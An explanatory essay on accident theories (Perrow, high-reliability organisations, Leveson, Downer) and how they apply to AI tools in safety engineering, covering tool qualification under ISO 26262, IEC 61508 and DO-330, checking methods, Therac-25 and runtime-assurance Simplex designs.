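In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are bound to have serious accidents, however well people run them. Engineers can improve designs and reviews, and give supervisors better instruments, more practice and more time, but in his view no amount of such improvement is enough in these systems. Other researchers have disputed this ever since. Several authors now apply the theory to AI.

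### Perrow's grid

Perrow uses "complexity" to mean that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can easily see. If one station on an assembly line breaks down, the stations after it stop, and everyone can see why. But a chemical plant may use waste heat from a late step to warm an earlier one, so a fault near the end can show up as a strange temperature near the beginning. Complex systems also tend to have controls that serve several purposes and instruments that measure things only indirectly.

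Tight coupling, as in the reactor without a water tank, leaves little time to intervene. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article by Perrow, adds that the steps must follow a fixed order and that people can't improvise substitutes, so designers have to provide every backup in advance. He sorts industries by both properties:

| | Simple interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
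| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities, research firms |

When a dam cracks, operators can't stop the water, but they understand the problem. Universities often face unexpected problems, but they usually have time to deal with them. In systems in the top right corner of Perrow's chart, several small failures can combine in a way that confuses the operators, and the trouble spreads before they work out what is happening. Perrow calls this a normal accident, or system accident, because it comes from the nature of the system, though he accepts that it may be very rare.

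Tight coupling and complexity also call for opposite kinds of organisation. Tight coupling requires central control, because there is no time for discussion and only the people at the top can see the whole system. Complexity requires local discretion, because the people next to the equipment are the most likely to understand an odd combination of faults. Perrow doubted that an organisation could have both. He concluded that society should abandon, scale back or redesign the complex, tightly coupled systems that could kill hundreds of people at once.

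### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. He describes it in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981).

1. Water probably leaked through a faulty valve into the equipment that purifies the plant's water. The pumps that supplied the steam generators stopped, and the turbine and then the reactor shut down.
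2. Emergency pumps started, but two valves in their pipes were closed, because someone had forgotten to reopen them after a test. The steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes.
3. The reactor was now losing less heat, so its pressure rose and a relief valve opened. It should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped.
4. An indicator in the control room showed the valve as closed. It registered only the signal to close, not the valve's position.
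5. Other emergency pumps injected water into the reactor. The operators saw the level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure. They cut the injection back, because they had learned that a completely full pressuriser could damage the plant.
6. The level was misleading because steam was forming in the core, and no instrument directly showed how much water covered the fuel. The core ran partly dry, and more than half of it melted.

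About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived worked out what was wrong, which probably saved the rest of the core. The reactor building contained most of the radioactive material.

Perrow counts four failures, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them by itself. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, presumably the indicator. Operators told investigators that with one or two thousand valves in the plant, they expected to find one or two in the wrong position from time to time. One operator knew of about five such cases in the reactor's short history. A thousand valves make about 500,000 pairs and 41 billion groups of four, so nobody can train for every combination.

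Perrow's own article also contains much of the case against his view. Relief valves of this kind had already failed at least 11 times at other plants. In September 1977 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had a very similar accident at 9% power, and its operators also cut back the injection. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, then proposed warning every plant with this equipment. Their memo circulated within the company for more than a year and reached the plants only after the Three Mile Island meltdown, which a short letter might have prevented.

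Perrow answers that warnings stand out only after an accident. American plants sent the regulator about 2,000 incident reports a year, and the operators would have had to remember the right one and recognise which kind of accident was happening. Instructions introduced after the accident proved dangerous at another plant within months, and the industry largely reversed them.

Perrow also counted at least 16 serious accidents or near accidents at American reactors and forecast about 16 more in the next 400 reactor-years, or one every 25. American plants have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. At his rate, they would have had over 160 serious accidents or near accidents, but he did not define "near accident" precisely enough for anyone to check.

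### Organisations with good safety records

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley began to study organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. They observed aircraft carriers, American air traffic control and an electricity company. With the psychologist Karl Weick and others, they tried to identify what these organisations had in common.

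Weick and two colleagues later listed five habits of these organisations. Their people treat small errors as signs of bigger trouble, distrust simple explanations, watch current operations closely and prepare to recover from surprises. They also let whoever knows most about a problem decide, regardless of rank. This last habit is the school's answer to Perrow's dilemma. On an aircraft carrier, officers normally give the orders, but even the lowest-ranking seaman can stop a landing.

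The researchers chose these organisations for their good records, so it is hard to tell how much the habits contributed. Suppose 1,000 plants each have a 2% chance of an accident every year. After 20 years, about 670 will have had none, by luck. If 60% of the plants hold daily safety briefings, so will about 400 of the accident-free ones, and a researcher who visits only accident-free plants may credit the briefings. Perrow makes a similar complaint about accident investigators, who blame the conditions they find at a wrecked plant without checking how many undamaged plants have the same conditions.

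The engineer Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, doubts that the examples contradict Perrow. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that air traffic control is safe because its designers loosened the coupling. They divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can likewise postpone landings in bad weather.

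The seaman's authority to stop a landing works because stopping one is almost always safe at sea. At busy airports, some pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. A pilot breaking off a landing there needs information about the whole airport, so Perrow's dilemma applies there too.

La Porte and a colleague wrote that people in these organisations know "almost everything technical" about their work. Few high-risk organisations have that much knowledge. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) give the opposite example of the Space Shuttle, which had more than 4,000 highly critical components and over 3,000 NASA waivers allowing flights with unresolved problems. They also point out that the accident rate for carrier landings is fairly high. The five habits are still sensible and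 mostly cheap, but these studies can't show how many accidents the habits prevent.

### Near misses with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made it sound the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. Someone drove onto the runway and stopped them.

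Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. He added that military organisations often failed to learn from near misses because people protected their own interests.

The alarm network at Volk Field was itself a safety measure. Backups can fail together through a common cause. Sagan argued that they can also make a system more dangerous, because they add parts that can interact and encourage people to be less careful or take more risks. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

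In an invented example, a plant needs its shutdown system once a year. Each system fails one time in 100, independently of the others, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing an accident itself. With n systems, the yearly risk is about

0.01ⁿ + n × 0.0001

The risk is 101 in 10,000 with one system and 3 in 10,000 with two. A third system does not reduce it, and a fourth raises it to 4 in 10,000.

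Leveson and colleagues note that Sagan's near misses could be evidence of either luck or strong defences. No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident in just over 80 years. The rule used earlier for faultless test answers gives 95% confidence only that the annual chance of such an accident is below about 1 in 27, so the record does little to settle the question.

### Accidents without a broken part

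Leveson thinks both schools wrongly assume that accidents begin with something failing. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost in December 1999, probably because its software treated a brief false signal from the unfolding legs as a sign of landing and shut the engines down in mid-air. Such signals were normal, and the legs, software and engines had all worked as specified.

In Leveson's theory, accidents happen when nobody adequately controls the interactions between parts. A controller, whether a person or a program, needs a goal, a way to act, feedback, and an accurate picture of the process it controls. The operators at Three Mile Island had the right goal and working pumps, but they had too little feedback, so their picture of the reactor was wrong. The same analysis applies to managers and regulators, who control the organisation as operators control the plant.

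Leveson and colleagues accept that complexity and coupling increase risk, but not that accidents are inevitable. They object that Perrow considers mainly redundancy as a remedy, although engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its coupling. Shipbuilders can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. They also object that Perrow rates whole industries, when two plants in the same industry can have very different designs. (They add that he puts manufacturing in the safest corner even though chemical plants have many accidents. This is unfair, since his grid lists chemical plants separately, in the dangerous corner.)

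Perrow is closer to this position than his book's reputation suggests. He writes that almost all systems that started in the dangerous corner have moved out of it, and that nuclear plants may do so in time. The remaining disagreement is largely about money, because simpler and looser designs are often less efficient and Perrow expects companies under competitive pressure to avoid them.

Leveson's approach depends on engineers knowing which interactions to control. A lander should obviously never stop its engines in flight, but the programmers could enforce that rule only if somebody told them that the legs could send a false signal.

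### Reasonable beliefs that are false

Some accidents happen without complexity or tight coupling. In April 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost several metres of its cabin roof at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the aircraft. Boeing's engineers had believed that a crack in the skin would turn when it reached a reinforcing strip and open a small flap, which would let the air out safely. They had tested this on a fuselage. But after nearly 90,000 flights, the Aloha aircraft had many tiny cracks along a row of rivets, and these cracks joined up.

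The sociologist John Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one that happens because something engineers had good reason to believe turns out to be false. Every test differs from real use in some respects, and engineers have to judge which differences matter. Even careful engineers will sometimes judge wrongly. If Downer is right, such accidents should be most common with new technology and become rarer as engineers learn from them. Engineers learn less from Perrow's coincidences, because the same combination of failures rarely occurs twice.

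The Aloha accident may have been avoidable, since investigators blamed the airline's maintenance programme for missing the damage. The dispute over Sleipner also showed how hard it is to decide in hindsight which beliefs were reasonable. Even so, Downer describes a real limit on testing, and AI tools seem especially exposed to it. An engineer who relies on a benchmark score assumes that the test questions resemble the job in every way that matters.

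### What "inevitable" means

In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins objects that Perrow's theory applies to very few accidents and that its concepts are too vague to show which ones. Perrow himself excludes Chernobyl, Bhopal and the Challenger space shuttle, because he thinks people could have avoided the large mistakes behind them. In a separate 2001 article, Hopkins argued that even Three Mile Island was an ordinary management failure.

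Perrow also admitted in a footnote that he may have placed some industries on the grid partly by how often they had accidents. If so, the grid can't explain those accident rates. Sammarco (2005) tried to solve part of this problem by measuring complexity from a system's written requirements. Engineers could then score a design before it had an accident record, though someone would still have to show that the score predicts accidents.

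"Inevitable" is equally slippery. If it means only that the chance of an accident is above zero, then it is true of bakeries too. With a constant chance p per year, the chance of at least one accident in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which approaches 1 if one waits long enough. How long matters a great deal, as the figures for 100 reactors running for 40 years show:

| Chance of a meltdown per reactor-year | Chance of at least one meltdown |
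|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 33% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4% |

If the risk keeps falling, an accident may never happen, even with unlimited time. The risk of dying on a commercial flight fell 39-fold in roughly half a century, or about 7% a year. If a plant starts with a 1% yearly chance of an accident and that chance falls at the same rate forever, the plant has about a 13% chance of ever having one.

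Perrow's claim is more interesting if it means that complexity and coupling set a minimum risk that better management can't reduce. Aviation's safety record shows that any such minimum must be very low for aircraft, which he classed as both complex and tightly coupled. If he replied that aviation became safer partly by loosening its coupling, his theory would amount to advice to loosen coupling, which Leveson would also give.

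Researchers could test the theories by rating the design and management of many plants without knowing their accident records, then comparing the ratings with the records. Perrow's theory predicts that design will affect accident rates even among well-run plants. The high-reliability researchers would expect large differences in accident rates between plants of the same design. To test Downer's argument, researchers could also compare accident rates by the age of the technology.

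Such a study would need about 12,000 plant-years of data from each group to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, plants that have an accident every 1,000 plant-years from plants that have one every 500. If near misses are a hundred times as common as accidents, a study that counted them instead would need only 120 plant-years from each group. But well-run plants probably report more of their near misses, so they could look worse than badly run ones.

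### Applying the theories to AI

Maas (2018) argues in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* that AI systems have all the features in Perrow's theory. Many trained models reach their outputs in ways nobody can fully trace, and the systems often act too fast for people to stop a mistake. Their developers also have goals other than safety. Maas allows for exceptions, such as when a slow human institution has time to find errors before it acts on the output. Most engineering documents fall under this exception, at least while people still take weeks to review them.

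Maas's argument has the weakness that Hopkins identified, because it classifies AI systems without measuring their complexity or coupling. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI system requires an account of its actual interactions.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's theory instead. It discusses a 2016 crash in Florida in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla said neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the lorry's white side against a bright sky. Investigators found that the system was not designed to recognise crossing traffic and that it let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. A more accurate camera might have helped, but so would a rule that kept Autopilot off roads with crossing traffic. Such a rule limits the harm from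 a model's mistakes without anyone having to predict them all.

Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, writes that people and AI together must work as a high-reliability organisation wherever errors could be catastrophic. This is a demanding standard, because the organisations in the original studies had stable technology that they understood almost completely, whereas AI models change every few months. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls for retesting any AI agent after a software update. It also warns that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together, which was also the problem with the lander.

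These authors mostly discuss AI in general. For a given engineering tool, the answer depends on what it does.

An LLM that drafts documents adds no parts to a plant, but it can add hidden links between the documents. If one model writes the hazard log, the code and the tests, a single misreading can affect all three. A trained controller makes the plant more complex, because a dirty sensor at one end may now move a valve at the other. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues more generally that adding AI components makes a system harder to understand. But AI can also help people understand a plant. A good search tool might have found the Davis-Besse accident among thousands of reports if someone at Three Mile Island had known to look for a stuck valve.

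Installing an AI controller in a plant changes how quickly a wrong decision takes effect, but a tank that held ten minutes of cooling water still holds ten minutes. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) notes that automation can tighten coupling and speed up actions until people have no chance to intervene. A tool that predicts a bearing failure three weeks ahead loosens coupling by giving the crew time for a repair, unless the company responds by keeping fewer spare pumps.

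AI tools probably have their clearest effect on slack, the time between one stage of the work and the next. Suppose a wrong stopping time sits in the pump's documents for ten weeks while people write the code, the tests and the safety case. If there is a 5% chance each week that somebody notices it by chance, perhaps because they once worked with that pump, the chance of discovery is about 40%. If AI agents produce the same documents in one working day, it is about 1%. No procedure lists this kind of accidental checking, so a firm that speeds up its work may lose it without realising.

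## Methods for stopping errors before they cause harm

A firm that uses AI tools to work faster needs deliberate checks to replace the accidental ones that slower work provided. Most checking methods predate AI tools, and engineers know fairly well where these methods fail.

### Tool qualification

Engineers have relied on imperfect software tools for decades. A faulty compiler, for instance, can introduce an error into a correctly written program. Safety standards therefore sometimes require evidence about the tool itself, known as tool qualification, before engineers may use its output without fully checking it.

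Under the car standard ISO 26262, engineers proceed roughly as follows. (Siemens, which sells chip-design software, summarises the definitions.)

1. They describe what they will use the tool for, such as writing part of the code for a car's brakes.
2. They ask whether a mistake by the tool could put an error into the car or leave one undetected. If they can argue that it could not, the tool impact is TI1. Otherwise it is TI2.
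3. They estimate how likely they are to prevent or catch such a mistake. High confidence means TD1, medium confidence TD2, and anything less TD3.
4. They combine the two ratings into a tool confidence level (TCL).
5. At TCL2 or TCL3 they qualify the tool. They can show a long record of successful use, evaluate how the vendor developed it, test it against its requirements, or show that the vendor followed a safety standard. For a TCL3 tool and the highest safety level, ASIL D, ISO 26262 favours the last two.

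| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?*, published by Validas, a firm that qualifies tools, explains that a tool can get this rating either because it can't affect safety or because the existing process of the company using it would very probably catch its errors. The rating therefore applies to a particular use of a tool, and the same LLM could be TCL1 in one project and TCL3 in another with less testing.

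IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts tools by what they produce. EL-Sayed's *IEC 61508* (2024) puts a text editor in class T1, because its output doesn't contribute to the running program. It puts a fault-finding code analyser in T2, because the analyser can miss an error but can't create one, and a compiler in T3, because a compiler can create one.

Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?* notes that aviation's DO-330 standard has five tool qualification levels (TQLs). The strictest, TQL-1, is for tools that write part of the most critical flight software, and TQL-5 is mostly for tools that can miss errors but not introduce them. Engineers need to qualify a tool only if they use it to skip or reduce a required check and nobody verifies its output in another way.

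The three schemes treat an LLM that writes code and an LLM that drafts a hazard list very differently:

| | LLM that drafts control code | LLM that drafts a hazard list |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | TI2. TCL1 if independent tests and reviews would very probably catch its mistakes, TCL3 if not | TI2. Reviewers can't reliably catch omissions, so TD3 and TCL3 |
| IEC 61508 | T3 | T1, so no qualification |
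| DO-330 | Up to TQL-1, unless engineers verify all the code | Usually outside its scope, because aircraft hazard analysis follows other standards |

The T1 classification in the middle row looks wrong, because a hazard missing from the analysis can leave the plant without an entire shutdown. EL-Sayed illustrates this weakness with safety-analysis tools, whose errors can affect safety even though IEC 61508 requires neither qualification nor a risk assessment of a T1 tool.

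A draft of the standard's third edition, which EL-Sayed also describes, is closer to ISO 26262. For tools that can introduce errors into the most critical functions, it requires confidence levels ranging from 1, if users would see the mistakes directly in the output, to 4, if they have no good way to detect them. The draft still exempts tools whose errors have negligible impact compared with human errors. A vendor could try to claim this exemption for a hazard-list tool by arguing that people miss hazards too.

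### Where LLMs strain the scheme

Qualification works well for a compiler because a compiler has a written specification of exactly what it should do. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of work on a program that verifies software, reports that DO-330 requires such a specification, a plan for testing the tool against it, a process for handling faults, and control over which version people use. Nobody can write an equivalent specification for a tool that lists hazards, because "list every hazard" describes the job but gives a tester nothing to compare the output with.

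EL-Sayed states that engineers must qualify each new version of a tool, a process that *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) calls lengthy and expensive. If qualification takes four months and the vendor replaces its model every three months, each version is out of date before the firm finishes qualifying it. The firm could instead keep a copy of an open model and use it for years, but that model's faults would remain.

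A record of successful use is hard to build for the same reason. EL-Sayed calculates that software needs 3 million hours without a failure to support the lowest safety integrity level with 95% confidence. This figure is for software inside a product, but it gives a sense of scale. If 1,000 users each worked with a tool for 1,500 hours a year, they would need two years on a single version to reach 3 million hours, and somebody would have to notice every failure.

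The output can also vary between runs of the same version. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes three runs of the same hazard analysis with the models' randomness set as low as possible. Gemini 2.5 Flash listed 128 unsafe control actions every time. Claude Sonnet 4 listed 253 on average, with a standard deviation of about 17.

If a tool lists a particular hazard in 95% of its runs, it has an 86% chance (0.95³) of listing it every time in a three-run qualification test, so it would probably pass. Testers would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the omission at least once, and they could look for it only if they already knew about the hazard.

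Omissions matter most at step 3, where engineers estimate how likely they are to catch a mistake. To avoid the expense of qualification, a firm can write that an engineer reviews everything, claim TD1 and arrive at TCL1. The experiments on reviewers give little support for that claim when the mistake is an omission. A firm could test its own reviewers by deleting ten known hazards from a set of drafts and counting how many they restore. TD1 would be hard to defend if they restored only four.

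### A specification for AI in functional safety

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are working on rules on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TS 22440. BSI, the British standards body, says they are needed because the general functional safety standards don't fully cover AI. *Artificial intelligence*, a page by the German standards body DIN, lists three subjects: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI that people use to design, develop and verify safety functions. The third would cover an LLM that writes control code, and perhaps one that drafts a hazard list.

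The series has one part with requirements, one with guidance and one with examples. ISO/IEC registered the requirements as a project in May 2024, and the comment period on a committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The series is a technical specification, which carries less weight than a full international standard, and its text may still change. The public summaries don't cover what evidence a firm would need for an LLM whose output varies, so it is too early to tell whether the series solves the problems above.

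A technical report already published, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers the same three subjects. It describes risks and methods but sets no requirements, so a firm can follow it but cannot claim that its tool complies with it.

### What different checks can catch

Qualifying an LLM is so difficult that most firms will have to check its output instead. The costs in the table are rough estimates for one component of moderate size.

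| Check | Good at catching | Likely to miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand estimate | Results wrong by a factor of two, wrong units or signs | Errors of a few per cent, places nobody thought to check | Minutes to hours |
| Different solver | Faults in the first program or its database | Wrong loads or materials that both models share | Days, if a second engineer rebuilds the model |
| Physical test | Wrong assumptions about materials and behaviour | Conditions that the test leaves out | Weeks, and anything from thousands to millions of dollars |
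| Formal proof | Any violation of the stated property | Anything the property leaves out | Weeks to years |
| Second AI tool | Slips, contradictions, forgotten cases | Mistakes that both tools share | Minutes and a few dollars |

Repeating a calculation in a different solver catches modelling errors only if somebody builds the second model from the drawings. If an engineer exports the first model into another program, both programs calculate with the same errors, such as a wrong support. The comparison then tests only the solver, which is usually the most reliable part of the calculation.

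Checks can cost far less than the failures they prevent. If Sleipner's engineers had spent an hour on a hand estimate at each of 5,000 locations, at $150 an hour, the work would have cost $750,000, or about 0.1% of the eventual loss. But 5,000 hours is roughly three years of work for one person, and a firm has to commit to them before it knows that anything is wrong.

Proving software correct is expensive. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, reported in 2009 that proving its 8,700 lines of code correct had taken about 20 person-years. At $200,000 per person-year, that is about $460 a line. Kernel developers can spread this cost over many products, but developers of a control program for a single plant can't. Bloomfield and Rushby write that aviation uses very little formal verification and gets its good record mainly from code reviews, automatic code analysis and testing,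 which are also slow and expensive.

LLMs may make proofs less work to produce, because a proof is hard to find but easy to check. A small, well-tested program can check every step of a proof and reject it if any is wrong. Even an unreliable LLM can therefore be used to write the proof, as long as people have checked the statement that it proves. For example, a proof based on the incomplete tank requirement wouldn't protect the fitter.

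Some engineering calculations are similarly easy to check. In finite element analysis, the computer solves a large set of equations, which engineers write as

K × u = f

where f is the loads, K the stiffness of the structure and u the unknown movements. With n unknowns, the standard method for solving them takes about ⅔n³ arithmetic operations. To check a proposed answer, one multiplies K by u and sees whether the result is f, which takes about 2n². For 1,000 unknowns that is 667 million operations against 2 million, so checking is over 300 times cheaper. (Real solvers save work because most of K is zeros, which narrows the gap.) But this check shows only that u solves the equations. Whether K describes the real wall is a separate question, and it was K that went wrong at Sleipner.

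A reviewer can check one entry in a hazard list in a few minutes, but checking for missing entries takes about as long as writing the list, because the reviewer has to search the whole plant again. Control code is easier to check than a hazard list because one failing test is enough to show that a program is wrong. Even so, engineers can't practically run enough tests to prove that it is right.

Firms can therefore save the most time by using AI tools for tasks whose results can be checked quickly and independently. They will probably save much less time on hazard lists.

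### A hazard-analysis tool that checks itself

A vendor can also build checks into the tool. *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, a July 2026 study from Iowa State University, treats an LLM tool for STPA as a hazardous system and applies STPA to it. The researchers identified ways the tool could cause a bad safety analysis, such as inventing a standard or switching to a different model without notice. They turned these into 21 principles for what the tool writes and 8 for how the software around it works.

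Conventional code enforces many of the principles:

- For every command that every controller can give, the program creates four slots, one for each way STPA says a command can be unsafe. The LLM has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply.
- Eight automatic checks look for problems such as vague words ("adequate", "timely"), missing evidence, and standards that aren't on a reference list.
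- The tool won't produce a PDF or send an email while errors remain, unless an engineer gives a written reason. The engineer can always read the faulty draft.
- A log records every request to the model, along with the model and settings.

To test the 21 principles, the researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as fabricated citations, and graded the answers from 0 to 2. The average score rose from 1.03 without the principles to 1.85 with them, and the share of requests with fully safe answers rose from 10% to 80%. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest left the average score almost unchanged, at 1.05. Specific instructions are easy to add, so this result is useful to anyone who writes prompts for safety work.

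Adding the 8 principles about the surrounding software didn't improve the scores, which is unsurprising because logs and export rules can't change the answer to a single request. An early result also failed to replicate. The tool had seemed to find all 8 principles in its own design only with its most complete instructions, but in a more controlled repeat, it found 6 with no instructions and 3 with the full set.

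None of this shows whether the tool finds the hazards that matter. The researchers wrote both the principles and the grading rules, and no practising safety engineers scored the analyses independently. The checks also concern form, so "The controller shall close the valve within 200 milliseconds" would pass because it is measurable, even if the pipe bursts after 50 milliseconds. Much of the scoring depended on keywords, so longer text scored better. The tool found 4 of the 8 principles when given a 66-word description of its own design, and all 8 when given a 490-word description of the same parts.

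When one model's answers broke off in eight slots, the program filled them with "not applicable". The researchers present this as a safe way to handle the failure because the program also recorded it in its log. But a reviewer who reads only the report could mistake "not applicable" for a judgement that the command is harmless. A label such as "no answer" would be better.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that relying only on adjustments to an AI model as a safeguard is like having a fox guard the henhouse. This tool does better, since its slots and export rule are conventional code. But it checks only text, not the plant where the hazards are.

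### Therac-25

Some mistakes will get through any set of checks on documents and code, so engineers traditionally add safety hardware that doesn't depend on either. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited dropped such hardware from the design of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. At least three of them died as a result. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard account in 1993.

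The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For X-rays, a turntable moved a metal target into the path of an electron beam about a hundred times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. The target absorbed most of the beam's energy. Without it, the stronger beam could kill a patient, so the machine must never fire that beam unless the target was in place. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this, but the manufacturer, AECL, left much of the job to software on the Therac-25 and did not duplicate the hardware protection.

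At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to "e" for electrons. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and didn't register corrections made during that time. It moved the turntable to the electron position but kept the beam setting for X-rays. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which meant little to the operator, who pressed the key to proceed. The patient received a second overdose and died five months later. Less than a month after this accident, the same fault recurred in Tyler, and another patient died.

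A different fault caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington. The software skipped a check of the turntable whenever a counter was zero. The counter went up by one on each pass through part of the program, but it could hold only 256 values, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If an operator pressed a button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong position. A tester who pressed the button at 100 random moments would have had about a two in three chance of missing the fault.

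The Therac-20 also had the Tyler fault. After the accidents, a physicist in Chicago found that students who typed unusual sequences on a Therac-20 often blew its fuses. Hardware interlocks had been cutting off the beam, so nobody was hurt and nobody had realised that the software was wrong. AECL had reused software from its older machines, and that software's good record was partly due to the interlocks.

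In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors and put the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, a number with no real basis for software. Later corrections included hardware to shut off the beam independently of the program.

A plant might be tempted to remove a pump's relief valve after an AI controller has run the pump for two years with no record of the valve opening. That record is some evidence that the controller works if the valve really stayed shut, but little evidence if it opened and nobody wrote it down. Plants should therefore keep the valve and investigate each time it opens.

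### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance uses software to prevent hazards that no simple device can stop, such as a drone hitting a wall, much as a relief valve prevents excess pressure. In the usual design, called the Simplex architecture, a complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the system while the system remains safe. When a switching rule applies, a monitor hands control to a simple fallback controller.

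*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the fallback controller need not offer the same functions as the complex controller it overrides. The fallback might do nothing more than stop the machine. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the F-16's ground collision avoidance system, in which the fallback is a preset roll and pull-up and the complex controller is the pilot.

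The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed. Engineers work out the states from which the fallback can always bring the system back without letting it leave the safe region. *Certified Control* (2021) calls these states the recovery region, and the monitor switches when the system reaches the edge of that region.

Suppose a trained controller runs the piston pump to save energy, and the fallback cuts the power. The pipe can bear 16 bar, the pressure rises by at most 0.5 bar per second, the monitor checks once a second, and the pump takes 10 seconds to stop. The monitor then has to switch at

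16 − 0.5 × (1 + 10) = 10.5 bar

The normal pressure is 10 bar, which leaves the trained controller very little room below the limit, so the plant will often stop unnecessarily. A faster fallback would help more than a more capable controller, because a valve that could release the pressure within 2 seconds would raise the limit to 14.5 bar.

The monitor also depends on the earlier calculations. If the engineers still believe that the pump stops in 3 seconds, they will set the limit at 14 bar, and the pressure could reach 19.5 bar. A spring-loaded relief valve doesn't depend on the stopping time, which is another reason to keep it.

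Runtime assurance works only if the fallback controller starts in time. In 2019, Ankush Desai and colleagues at Berkeley reported that a simulated drone had flown about 1,500 km in 104 hours under runtime assurance. Complex controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time, and fallbacks took over and avoided a likely failure 109 times. The drone still crashed 34 times, in each case because the computer started the fallback too late after the monitor had switched correctly. If the 109 cases don't include these crashes, the fallback started in time in about three-quarters of emergencies. The team expected that an operating system with guaranteed timing would prevent these crashes.

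Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe a system that splits one computer into two isolated parts. The neural network runs in one part, under an ordinary operating system that they treat as untrustworthy. The other part handles the monitor, the fallback, the sensors and the motor commands, with guaranteed timing. If the network responds late or crashes, the fallback takes over. They tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, and report that the fallback prevented failures that the neural network would have caused.

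The pendulum and the rover needed different switching rules. The pendulum is simple enough for engineers to calculate a recovery region. For the rover, they instead set limits on speed and distance from obstacles. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar simplification at nuclear plants, where protection systems enforce limits on pressure, temperature and flow without needing a detailed picture of the core. Nesti and colleagues warn that switching back and forth between two controllers can make a system unstable, so the monitor shouldn't return control as soon as the danger has passed.

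Sometimes nobody can verify the fallback either. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) address this problem in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. Before accepting each command, their monitor checks that a complete plan would let the system carry out the command and still reach safety afterwards. If the plan fails the check, the system follows the last plan that passed. The researchers proved that this design is safe and used it to prevent collisions in groups of F-16s, even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

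Such a proof holds only if the monitor has accurate information about the aircraft. If the position data are wrong, the monitor can approve an unsafe plan, much as MCAS relied on a faulty sensor. The monitor also has to finish its predictions within the available computing time, which gets harder as the system gets larger. Runtime assurance can't help with a bridge or a hazard log, because neither has a backup controller to switch to.

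### Who answers for the result

For drawings and safety documents, the last safeguard is usually a named person. In the United States, a licensed engineer who stamps a design confirms that they were in "responsible charge" of it, meaning they directed the work and made or approved its engineering decisions. Using an AI tool doesn't change this. In the NSPE ethics case described at the start, the society's review board objected that the engineer had not checked the drafting tool's output thoroughly enough to be in responsible charge, but it did not object to the tool itself.

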